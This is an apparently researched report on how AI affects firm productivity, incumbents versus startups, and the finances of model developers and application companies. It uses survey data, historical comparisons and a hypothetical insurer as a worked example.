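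All the startups received credits to pay for AI, access to leading models and technical training over a ten-week programme. The researchers randomly assigned some to study how other companies had reorganised their work, teams and business models around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The two groups therefore had the same tools and technical help but different knowledge of how other firms used them.

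| Outcome | Startups that saw the case studies, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI discovered | 44% more, mostly in product development and strategy |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment they wanted | 39.5% less |
| Demand for staff | No change |

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes two of the firms. One built a chain of AI steps that sorted contracts, checked compliance and priced bids. It hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme. The other, in field services, replaced its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules.

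The largest revenue gains came in the top tenth of firms, so a typical participant should not have expected to nearly double its revenue. For example, if ten startups each earn $1,000, and in another ten, nine earn $1,000 and one earns $10,000, the second group's average revenue is 1.9 times the first's, though nine of its ten members earned no more than the firms in the first. The experiment was less lopsided than that, since the treated firms also completed more tasks and won customers more often.

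The startups were also tiny and young, so a few contracts could double their sales. The blogger thinkingaides writes in *The Mapping Problem* that founders reported their own data each week. The post adds that the researchers acknowledge the results might not extend to established firms or last beyond the programme.

The mapping problem probably does carry over to a big company, and may be worse there. Alder has far more departments where AI might be useful than a startup does, and most firms that use AI still use it in only a few. Case studies cost little compared with the technology, so Alder could try the same thing cheaply.

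Acting on the answer would be harder. A founder with four employees can change the whole business in a week, but at Alder a new way of settling claims needs agreement from the claims, legal and technology departments, and perhaps from a regulator. A startup also has no old routines to lose. McElheran and colleagues found that losing such routines did much of the damage in old factories. The experiment therefore supports the idea that established firms can find more uses for AI, but gives little evidence of how quickly they can turn those uses into revenue.

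If a few workshops can teach a company where to use AI profitably, they can teach its competitors too, so any lead it gains may not last.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. About nine in ten saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales volume per employee, over the previous three years, and about nine in ten saw none on jobs. The average productivity gain over that period was 0.29%. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%.

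Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives in the United States. The executives reported an average productivity gain from AI of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The researchers also calculated productivity gains from the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and staff numbers. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.5% and cut its workforce by 0.3%, revenue per employee rose by about 0.8%. By this measure, the gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

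*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest global survey, which is more recent but less representative. In May and June 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

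| Survey | Who answered | Period covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Three years to the winter of 2025–26 | 89% saw no effect on productivity |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Financial executives in the United States | 2025 | Average gain of 1.8% as reported, but 0.4% to 0.8% by calculation |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff at all levels in 97 countries | The year to mid-2026 | 37% saw some effect on operating profit |

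### Why the surveys disagree

The results differ less than they seem to, because they measure different stages between individual work and company profit. McKinsey's 80% is about people's own work, while the 37% is about company profit and includes firms where the effect was tiny. About 11% of executives in the four-country survey saw any effect, but they were asked about sales per employee, which falls between the two. A firm can raise profit without changing sales per employee, for instance by cancelling a software contract.

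The four-country survey also includes firms that don't use AI. Because 69% of the firms use it, at most about 16% of users had noticed an effect on productivity. Executives chose from five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, with 5% separating small changes from large ones. An executive who guessed that AI had added half a percent may well have picked "no impact". The researchers counted every small gain as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, so their average gain of 0.29% is approximate.

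The surveys had different respondents. Yotzov and colleagues used panels of executives recruited by central banks and a university, and tried to match each country's mix of firms. McKinsey's sample leans towards very large organisations, which have more departments where AI might help. Employees who are keen on AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it, though nobody has measured how much this affects the results.

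The gap between reported and calculated gains in Baslandze and colleagues' data is the most instructive, because both figures come from the same executives. The researchers think revenue takes time to reflect better work and doesn't capture some improvements in quality. Two of Alder's leaks would also make the reported gain larger than the calculated one. An executive who watches staff work faster may report a gain even if the saved time goes unused. And if a company passes its savings on in lower prices, revenue per employee doesn't rise, although customers are better off. The calculated figure is therefore closer to the value the firm keeps, while the reported one may be closer to the value AI creates.

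Baslandze and colleagues found the strongest gains where firms had invested in AI to develop new or better products, or to reach customers. Cutting costs mattered less. Similarly, firms that hired AI specialists before ChatGPT grew through new products without becoming more productive. This pattern makes sense because new revenue doesn't depend on finding a use for the minutes AI saves.

Executives' forecasts about AI deserve less weight than their reports of what has already happened. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. The executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week on average, so many of them were forecasting the effects of a technology they had little experience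 with.

### Results since AI agents spread

The two executive surveys closed in January 2026, before many companies had put AI agents to work, so their small numbers may already be out of date. McKinsey's survey is the best check so far. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was using agents at scale in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%. But the share of respondents who saw an effect on operating profit had not changed, and nor had the share who saw a large one.

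Slow reorganisation could explain this, as could the running costs of AI, which about 20% of respondents said had limited their organisation's use of it. Some progress may also not show up in the answers to the yes-or-no question about profit, because a firm that doubled its gain from AI would give the same answer as before. The effects were more common within departments. In supply chain management, 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI there reported lower costs, though most of them put the saving at 10% or less.

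The few respondents who reported large profits from AI were more likely to say that their organisations had fundamentally redesigned work and pursued growth as well as savings. This agrees with the startup experiment. But people in successful companies may be more likely to credit AI and to describe their changes as fundamental. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on making such changes.

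Companies can also save money by using AI to build software they would otherwise have bought, a gain that skips most of the steps between faster tasks and better company results. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with AI coding agents. The company saves the money as soon as it forgoes the contract, without having to find a use for freed time. Part of the saving goes to the coding agent's supplier, and the company has to maintain what it builds. The seller that loses the contract may be an established software firm or a company that sells AI applications.

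## When new technologies favour new firms

Alder, the established insurer, has customers, a licence and thirty years of claims files, and it can rent the same AI models as anyone else. The main argument against firms like Alder is that they often cannot reorganise, so newcomers without these assets make better use of a new technology. Economists have tested this argument mainly by studying electricity and computers.

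### Electricity and computers

Electricity and information technology each brought a wave of new companies to the American stock market, the first between 1895 and 1929 and the second after 1977. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, expect this pattern because a new firm has no money sunk in the old technology and can more easily organise itself around the new one. In both periods, the average age of the very largest companies also stopped rising or fell, as younger companies replaced older ones.

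The newcomers of the electrical age lasted longer than those of the computer age. Companies that listed in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, almost as much as those that listed in the 1970s, although total investment was nearly four times as large in the 1970s. In *Two Technological Revolutions*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) offer two reasons. Computer prices fell much faster than the prices of electricity and engines had, so each generation of computer companies soon faced rivals with better and cheaper equipment. Older companies also responded to the microcomputer fairly quickly, perhaps because they feared takeovers more than companies had seventy years before.

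Relative to other consumer prices, electricity and cars became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1960 and 1999, halving in price roughly every three years. Du calculates that the price of the cheapest AI models has been halving about every 1.1 years. If the same logic holds, a startup that builds an AI-based insurer today may lose its advantage to a younger startup before it has taken much business from Alder.

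The comparison between the two eras is more than twenty years old. Amazon accounted for 0.14% of the American stock market's value at the end of 2003 and is now one of the most valuable companies in the world, so an updated comparison might rank the computer-era companies higher. The share price data also don't separate companies that sold a new technology from those that used it. General Electric, Intel and Microsoft were sellers, while Walmart, another computer-era company, was a user. New companies can therefore outperform old ones even if sellers of the technology don't outperform its users.

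### How computers first lowered the value of old companies

American listed companies were worth 113% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1968 but 45% by 1974, and they stayed around that level for ten years. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, attributes the fall to the computer. Intel developed its first microprocessor in 1971, and investors could guess that cheap computing would make much of the old companies' equipment and know-how obsolete, but they could not yet buy shares in most of the companies that would benefit. Microsoft, for example, did not list until 1986. As such companies joined the market and grew, its value rose to 132% of GDP in 1996. Companies that were already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996.

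*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) explains why the stock market is slow to reflect the value of a new technology. A single entrepreneur often develops the technology, and share prices don't include its value until the business goes public or a listed company buys it. Some listed companies, usually large or old ones, stick with technologies that have lost momentum, and their shares fall. A valuable invention can therefore make business as a whole look less valuable for years.

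Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, agree that the established companies of the early 1970s were not ready to use computers. Shares fell furthest in the sectors that later invested most in computing. Jovanovic points out that oil-dependent sectors did no worse than others, which counts against the widely held view that the 1973 oil shock caused the fall. His review does not discuss the decade's high inflation, which could also have pushed share prices down.

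Evidence on individual companies is weaker. Jovanovic and Rousseau tested whether companies that had been listed longer did worse in sectors where computers became important, with an estimate covering 1971 to 1995.

In sectors where computing equipment and software later made up a fifth of capital, the older company's share price ended about 21% lower than the younger one's. Where they made up a twentieth, it ended about 7% lower. Between 1971 and 1975, however, the older companies had done better. Age and computing together explained only about 1% of the later differences in share price performance between companies. Companies that failed or merged dropped out of the data, which shrank from 2,218 companies to 843.

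Old companies also declined slowly. Those that had listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the market's value each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. Their share would halve in about 31 years at the first rate and about 20 years at the second.

Some technologies have favoured new firms much more than others have. The investor Elad Gil estimates that startups took 60% to 70% of the value from the internet but only about 20% of the value from mobile computing, with established companies taking the rest. These estimates are rough, and Gil makes his living by backing startups.

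### Which technologies old firms handle well

In *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025) looked for what separates the two cases. They took 10,876 twentieth-century inventions from Wikipedia and had a language model search the web for the company that first made a commercial success of each. They counted a company as young if it was less than ten years old at the time. They tracked who sold each invention rather than who invented it because old firms sometimes fail to use their own inventions. Bell Labs invented the transistor and Xerox the personal computer, but neither turned its invention into a business.

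Old firms' share of the successes roughly matched their share of American jobs, which is about 80%, so they were neither especially bad nor especially good at new technology. The comparison is rough because the job figures come from census data that begin in 1976, and because for many inventions the language model could not identify which kind of company had succeeded.

Business schools explain individual cases by how well the technology fitted what the company already did.

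| Technology | Who succeeded | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nylon | DuPont, then over 100 years old | Production resembled that of rayon |
| Antibiotics | Pfizer and Merck | Both already ran large-scale fermentation |
| Jet engines | General Electric and other old firms | General Electric already made turbines |
| Cars and aircraft | New companies | Production needed a different flow of work |
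| Software | Mostly new companies | Software rewards flexibility, while hardware rewards avoiding faults |
| Discount shops and airlines | New companies | Profit came from volume instead of high margins |

Such explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known. The classification of firms as old or young is also inconsistent. Crouzet and colleagues list cloud computing as a success for an established company, Amazon, but Amazon was eight years old when it launched its cloud business in 2002, which makes it young by their own ten-year rule.

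### How old rules slow a new business

Crouzet and colleagues built a mathematical model to make the idea of fit precise. In the model, a firm starts with one business, and each team's manager hires the mix of occupations that produces the most with existing technology. Every occupation has a typical working style. In the car industry, for example, hardware engineers concentrate on detail and preventing errors, while software engineers need to be flexible and creative. A team's working style is the average of its members' styles.

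A firm that meets a new kind of problem pays to solve it and writes a rule, so that the same problem costs nothing next time. Older firms have more of these rules.

Then a new technology makes a second business possible, and this business needs a different mix of occupations. When it meets a problem, its managers propose a solution, and the managers of the old business may object. The chance that they object, Δ, is larger when the two businesses' working styles are further apart. After each objection, the new managers must go through the old rules and justify their proposal. This takes an amount of time, γ, which grows with the number of rules. The new business then produces only a fraction

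η = 1 − γ × Δ

of what it could have produced without the disputes. Each new team earns less, so the firm opens fewer of them and grows more slowly.

Age does a firm little harm when working styles hardly change, because γ matters only when Δ is large. Suppose the old way of handling claims costs $100 a policy, and a new way would cost $90 if there were no disputes. Let γ be 0.5 at Alder, which has many rules, and 0.05 at Cedar, the startup.

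| | Alder's output and cost | Cedar's output and cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps clerks with their present work (Δ = 0.05) | 97.5%, $92.30 a policy | 99.8%, $90.20 a policy |
| A claims business redesigned around AI (Δ = 0.4) | 80%, $112.50 a policy | 98%, $91.80 a policy |

When AI only helps the clerks, Alder, the established firm, gets most of the saving. The redesigned business would cost Alder more than its old way of working, so Alder would sensibly reject it, while Cedar, the new firm, could run it for $91.80. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a well-managed old firm can turn down a technology that suits a new one.

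In the model, the new business takes no customers from the old one, and firms compete only for the managers who can run the new business. The model therefore explains why old firms miss new opportunities, but not whether new firms will take old firms' existing business.

Crouzet and colleagues tested the assumption about rules using employees' online reviews of their employers. They used a language model to identify reviews that mentioned the presence or lack of rules, and reviews that complained about time-wasting meetings or praised their absence. Staff at older companies more often mentioned rules and complained about meetings.

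### Testing the model

The researchers could not observe disputes between managers, so they estimated how much new technology would change each industry's working style. A US government database scores every occupation from 1 to 5 on 16 characteristics, such as attention to detail, stress tolerance and innovation. The researchers averaged these scores across each industry's workforce to measure its current style.

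They then compared the text of new patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. When an industry's patents resemble an occupation's routine tasks, the industry tends to employ fewer people in that occupation five years later, and when they resemble its non-routine tasks, it tends to employ more. They used these patterns to predict each industry's mix of occupations five years ahead, and so its future style. They measured change as the distance between the present and predicted styles.

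The table shows the outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger change in style. The figures for listed companies at ages 5 and 50 are calculated from the researchers' estimates of how the effect varies with age.

| Group | Outcome | Younger firms | Older firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | Venture investment in the next year | 31% to 39% more | Not applicable |
| Listed companies | Sales growth over five years | 2.0 points faster at age 5 | 2.6 points slower at age 50 |
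| Listed companies | Growth in jobs over five years | 2.1 points faster at age 5 | 2.0 points slower at age 50 |
| American employers up to 25 years old | Growth in jobs over five years | 3.5 points faster at ages 1 to 5 | 1.1 points faster at ages 16 to 20 |

The venture investment result is about 0.3 log points. All the results are in the direction the model predicts, but the differences among listed companies are modest. The 4.6-point gap in sales growth over five years is less than one point a year. Young firms gained on old ones, but not fast enough to replace them within a decade.

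Crouzet and colleagues also conclude that the amount of new technology does not matter, because the total number of patents has no significant link with venture investment. But their results do show a significant link for breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble many later ones. Industries one standard deviation higher on that measure attracted about 0.43 log points more venture investment, compared with 0.28 for the change in style in the same calculation. The conclusion is safer for listed companies, among which no patent measure clearly favoured young firms over old ones.

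Older companies did worse when styles changed, even after the researchers allowed for size, and larger ones added jobs slightly faster. A shortage of money did not explain the results either. On this evidence, Alder's problem would be its age and accumulated rules rather than its number of employees.

The measure detects a change in how an industry works only if the mix of occupations changes, so it would miss the change at a law firm that kept the same lawyers but had them work in a completely different way. The patents date from 2003 to 2019, before ChatGPT. The tests also leave out finance and insurance, which are among the heaviest users of AI, so they don't cover firms like Alder.

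### What kind of technology is AI?

Established firms should handle AI well if it mostly fits into existing work, as DuPont handled nylon, but they should struggle if it needs a different organisation, as General Electric did each time it tried to enter software. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that when a technology also challenges the business model, "most companies can't make it".

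Most American firms that use AI still operate as they did before, which is the easier way to use it. They may use AI this way because it is all they can manage, so their experience does not show what AI could do in a firm designed for it.

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares AI-native startups with others of the same industry and age, using companies from the startup programme Y Combinator and American startups that first raised venture money between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native startups had 25% fewer staff. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. Investors valued them about as highly as the others.

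How much smaller AI startups are depends on the sample. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, they were 25% smaller among Y Combinator companies but only 12% smaller in a much wider sample from the data company PitchBook. The raw Y Combinator averages, 13 employees against 42, exaggerate the gap because they ignore industry and age. The comparison also depends on how companies are labelled. Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* explains that 990 of the 2,891 Y Combinator companies were classed as AI-native based on tags they chose themselves, and a startup that wants to attract investors has a reason to choose that tag.

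Kim and Koning also asked what makes AI-native startups different. These startups' job advertisements named AI coding tools such as Cursor about 2.6 times as often as other startups' did, but this did not predict a smaller staff. Building AI into the product predicted about ten fewer employees. One of their examples is FazeShift, whose ten employees sell software that sends invoices and collects payments, work for which an ordinary supplier would need many more people. The staffing gap was widest in service industries such as health care and media, where AI-native startups had roughly 30% of the staff of comparable firms.

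AI can be either kind of technology, depending on how a firm uses it. Giving Alder's clerks an AI assistant changes little about the organisation. Selling a policy that settles ordinary claims automatically would need more engineers and fewer clerks and managers, the kind of change that Crouzet and colleagues expect old firms to handle badly. But Birch can easily copy the assistant, and the uses of AI that might keep Alder ahead for longer are often the ones for which a new firm is better prepared.

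Kim and Koning compared startups with other startups, so their results do not show that AI-native firms beat established ones. They also describe their findings as correlations. Most of the firms they studied sell technology, so the findings may not apply to industries such as insurance, where an AI-native firm might still need many people to deal with regulators and difficult claims.

Their finding that investors valued AI startups in the PitchBook sample 76% more highly per employee doesn't show that those startups were more profitable, because a company can save on staff and spend the money elsewhere. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that AI-native startups spend as much as other startups or more, because the cost of running models replaces payroll. Suppose two startups are each worth $20 million and spend $3 million a year. One has 20 employees,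 and the other has 15 and spends the difference on AI models. The smaller one is worth a third more per employee, although both have the same costs.

### How established firms can respond

Alder could put the new claims business in a separate company with its own staff and rules. Crouzet and colleagues assume that businesses within one firm can never be fully separated, because they share functions such as IT, marketing and personnel. They don't regard businesses that share only an owner, such as the companies in an investment fund, as one firm. The distinction would not matter to Alder's shareholders, who would own both companies.

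Separation has a drawback, though, because Alder's advantage over Cedar comes from what the new business would share with the existing one. With its own rules, a separate company could run a policy for about $92, but finding its own customers would add $25 a policy in its early years, as it does for Cedar. The total of about $117 is slightly more than the $112.50 it would cost inside Alder, so the separate company would become cheaper only once it had built up a customer base. If it sold to Alder's customers instead, Alder's managers would want a say in its prices and complaint handling, and the disputes would return.

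Alder could also wait and buy Cedar. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, argue that takeovers have done much to speed the spread of new technology, much as the birth and death of firms have. Takeovers of American companies surged from 1980, after large companies had lost value, and by 1990 large companies' shares had regained their 1968 position relative to small ones. But Jovanovic notes that many of the new giants, such as Microsoft and Dell, were themselves young, so the recovery is weaker evidence that old firms regained ground than it seems.

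The price of a takeover determines how the buyer and seller split the gains. If the startup Cedar is worth $50 million alone and $80 million to either Alder or Birch, the two established firms will bid against each other until Cedar's owners receive nearly $80 million. Alder profits only if Cedar is worth more to Alder than to anyone else. If Alder's claims files raised Cedar's value to $95 million, for instance, Alder could keep up to $15 million. The best startups may also refuse to sell. Crouzet and colleagues cite earlier research showing that startups in fast-changing technologies are more likely to list on the stock market than to sell themselves.

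Another advantage of waiting is that Cedar and its rivals pay for the failed experiments. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that companies may have been slow to buy computers partly because prices were falling so fast that it made sense to wait. The *Mapping AI into Production* experiment showed that examples from other firms are useful too. But Alder would still have the same rule book after learning what to build. Crouzet and colleagues think old firms struggle more with reorganising than with learning.

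Old firms usually have some time to respond. New computer companies did not lift the stock market until more than ten years after the first microprocessor, and Microsoft went public eleven years after its founding. If Cedar starts with 10,000 policies and doubles every year, it will need almost seven years to reach Alder's million. Other AI companies are growing faster than that, and Walker writes that AI-native applications are growing more quickly than any earlier technology companies. An insurer has to set aside more capital as it grows, which will probably slow Cedar down.

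Alder has to use those years to shorten its disputes. In the example, the redesigned business becomes cheaper than the old one only when γ falls below 0.25, half its present level. Cutting rules at random would be dangerous, because those rules also keep the old business running. McElheran and colleagues found that old factories that adopted AI lost productivity partly because they dropped useful management routines.

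## What standalone AI companies have earned

Alder and Cedar both pay AI suppliers, whichever of them wins the policyholders. Two model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, take 89% of all AI startups' revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. OpenAI is still private and was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, less than half as much.

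Anthropic had to publish its accounts before the sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cover the latest quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises the investor documents through which OpenAI's results reached the press.

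| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating result without share-based pay | Profit of about $2.5 billion (also without donations) | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating result with all costs | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of $13.5 billion |

Anthropic is close to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the last seven. It attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation matching, it would have made about $1.4 billion that quarter.

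The company's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion, but nearly all of it was an accounting entry. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. By Sacra's count, its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months.

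Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a better reason for doubt. They total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) puts the payments due by the end of September 2027 at $69.8 billion. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $67.8 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing just to pay for the computing it has already ordered.

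OpenAI is much further from a profit. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from about $1.50 in the second, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including $2.6 billion of share-based pay, the third-quarter loss was $1.35 per dollar. In 2025 the company lost $20.9 billion on $13.1 billion of revenue, or $1.60 per dollar. Its losses are shrinking relative to revenue but still growing in total. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

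OpenAI's most often quoted figure is its annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI calculates this by adding its current subscriptions to a year's usage fees projected from recent use. The result was about 25% higher than four times the third quarter's actual revenue. It had also not moved for two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target. OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, a month after telling investors $70 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

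*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to OpenAI's newest model. GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of customers' spending on models through APIs, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. A model developer's lead over its rivals can be as short as Alder's.

The accounts also don't show whether selling a model is a good business once the developer has trained it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing bill, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, but that bill includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue from GPT-5 after paying for computing. A developer also has to recover the cost of training each model before a better one replaces it.

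### Whose money this is

Businesses provide most of this revenue. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. OpenAI gets over half of its revenue from companies. These payments are a poor measure of what a firm like Alder gains from AI, since the claims system in the first example saved five times its fee.

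A seller's revenue is a poor measure of what its customers gain, because it can fall while they gain more or rise while they gain nothing. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and its customers kept that money. Customers that were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, which is evidence that they expect something in return. Some of them have surely found valuable uses. But at the software company whose engineers had no spending limit, the AI bill grew far faster than the number of code changes.

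Some of the revenue also comes from companies that resell the AI. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half of its sales went through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Futurum Group warns in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) that Anthropic's way of recording such sales makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that record only their own share. If the marketplaces kept 20% of what they sold (a hypothetical figure), recording only Anthropic's share would reduce its revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.3 billion, still about 1.5 times OpenAI's.

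### Startups and older software companies

Application companies publish much less, so most comparisons rely on estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. Its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of about 500 American managers who choose AI products with a model of the sellers' revenue. It estimates that companies spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025 and that startups received 63% of it, up from 36% a year earlier.

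Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which again comes from an Anthropic investor, estimates that spending on AI in use grew about fivefold in a year, from $33 billion to $177 billion by September 2026. The leading model developers' share rose from 50% to 69%, or about $122 billion. This must be a yearly rate rather than money already spent, because Anthropic and OpenAI together took in well under half of $122 billion in the first nine months of the year. Menlo also estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies pay for access to models and OpenAI 31%. The two companies' reported revenues are in about the same proportion, so Menlo's stake in Anthropic doesn't seem to have distorted this estimate much.

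Applications made up $77.3 billion of the total, and the leading companies differ by type of work. According to the Anthropic investor's figures, companies built around AI hold 96% of the market for coding tools, while older software companies hold 91% of the market in IT operations, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, and their share is growing in all three.

Coding tools suit new companies for several reasons. An AI agent can change a program, run it and see whether it works, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's reputation. A developer can try a new tool without asking anybody. Tully and colleagues found that 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual users this way, compared with 7% for ordinary software. The code also belongs to the customer, so the old tool holds no records that the new one needs.

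Human resources software holds every employee's pay, contract and leave records, and the payroll has to be right every month. Replacing it means persuading several departments and moving the records, while the existing vendor can add an AI feature to a system the customer already runs. The records and the installed system are specialised assets in Teece's sense, and such assets protect vendors of personnel systems like Workday much better than they protect vendors of code editors.

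Finance doesn't fit this explanation well. It has official records and strict rules, yet in 2025 startups took 91% of the AI spending on finance and operations. Tully and colleagues think established companies such as Intuit, which makes the accounting program QuickBooks, release AI features slowly because their customers demand accuracy, leaving smaller buyers to startups. They add that the sums are still small.

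Menlo's 2025 count leaves out AI features inside existing software, and gives Intuit's assistant as an example. If Intuit adds an AI assistant to QuickBooks and raises the price by $5, the count includes none of that money, so it understates how well older software companies are doing. The "incumbents" in the Menlo figures are also sellers of software, so an insurer that uses AI to settle claims is counted as neither an incumbent nor a startup. The 63% and the 96% therefore compare new sellers with old ones, and don't show whether sellers gain more than users.

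### The costs of an application company

Suppose Elm, a startup, charges insurers $100 a year per user for an assistant that drafts letters. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, citing the research newsletter Exponential View, divides $100 spent on an AI application into $40 for the application company, $30 for the model developer and $30 for whoever runs the computers. On that split, Elm pays the developer $60, and the developer pays half of that to a cloud company.

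Elm's gross margin is then 40%. *Economics of the AI Supercycle* notes that cloud software used to have margins of 80% to 90% because serving another user cost almost nothing. Every letter Elm's assistant writes, by contrast, costs money. Elm has to pay its engineers, sales staff and rent out of the remaining $40, which helps explain why AI startups try to manage with fewer employees.

Elm also has to win customers and keep them. If a fifth leave each year, the average customer stays five years, and if two fifths leave, two and a half years. The table compares the gross profit Elm earns over a customer's whole stay with what an ordinary software company with an 85% margin would earn at the same price.

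| Customers who leave each year | Average stay | Elm's gross profit | Ordinary software company's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | $200 | $425 |
| 40% | 2.5 years | $100 | $213 |
| 80% | 15 months | $50 | $106 |

If Elm spends $60 on advertising and sales calls to win each user, it loses $10 per user in the last row, before paying its engineers. The ordinary company still makes $46. AI tools are easy to adopt, which hurts Elm here because a clerk who signed up in five minutes can leave just as quickly.

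Models have become much cheaper, which should help, but the bill also depends on how much they are used. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* finds that demand grew more than tenfold while the price of a given capability fell tenfold, though the investment firm acknowledges that it compares several different measures. Agents are one cause, because they work through many steps for each request. If the price of a model halves and Elm's assistant starts using four times as much of it, Elm's cost per user rises from $60 to $120, more than the user pays. Elm would then have to charge by use, limit what its customers can do, or switch to a free-to-use model. In the Anthropic investor's 2026 figures, models with public weights handle 19% of usage and receive 4% of the money.

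The model developer can also become Elm's rival. If it launches its own letter-writing assistant, it pays $30 a user for computing, while Elm pays $60 for the same model. At a price of $75, the developer keeps $45 a user and Elm, if it matches the price, keeps $15, so the developer doesn't need a better product to win. Elm's defence is something the developer lacks, such as an insurer's approval of its records or a professional who signs the letters.

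### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Most of this has already happened in the coding market. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's GitHub, was the first coding assistant to sell at scale and had Microsoft's customers and sales force, but Cursor, a code editor from a startup, overtook it. According to Tully and colleagues at Menlo (which has a stake in Anthropic, one of Cursor's suppliers), Cursor was earlier with features such as edits across many files at once, and it let developers use each new model as soon as it appeared, while Copilot depended on Microsoft's choice of partners. Cursor reached $200 million of revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. If the 96% share for coding in the 2026 figures is right, Copilot and all other products from older companies have at most about $1.4 billion of a $34 billion market.

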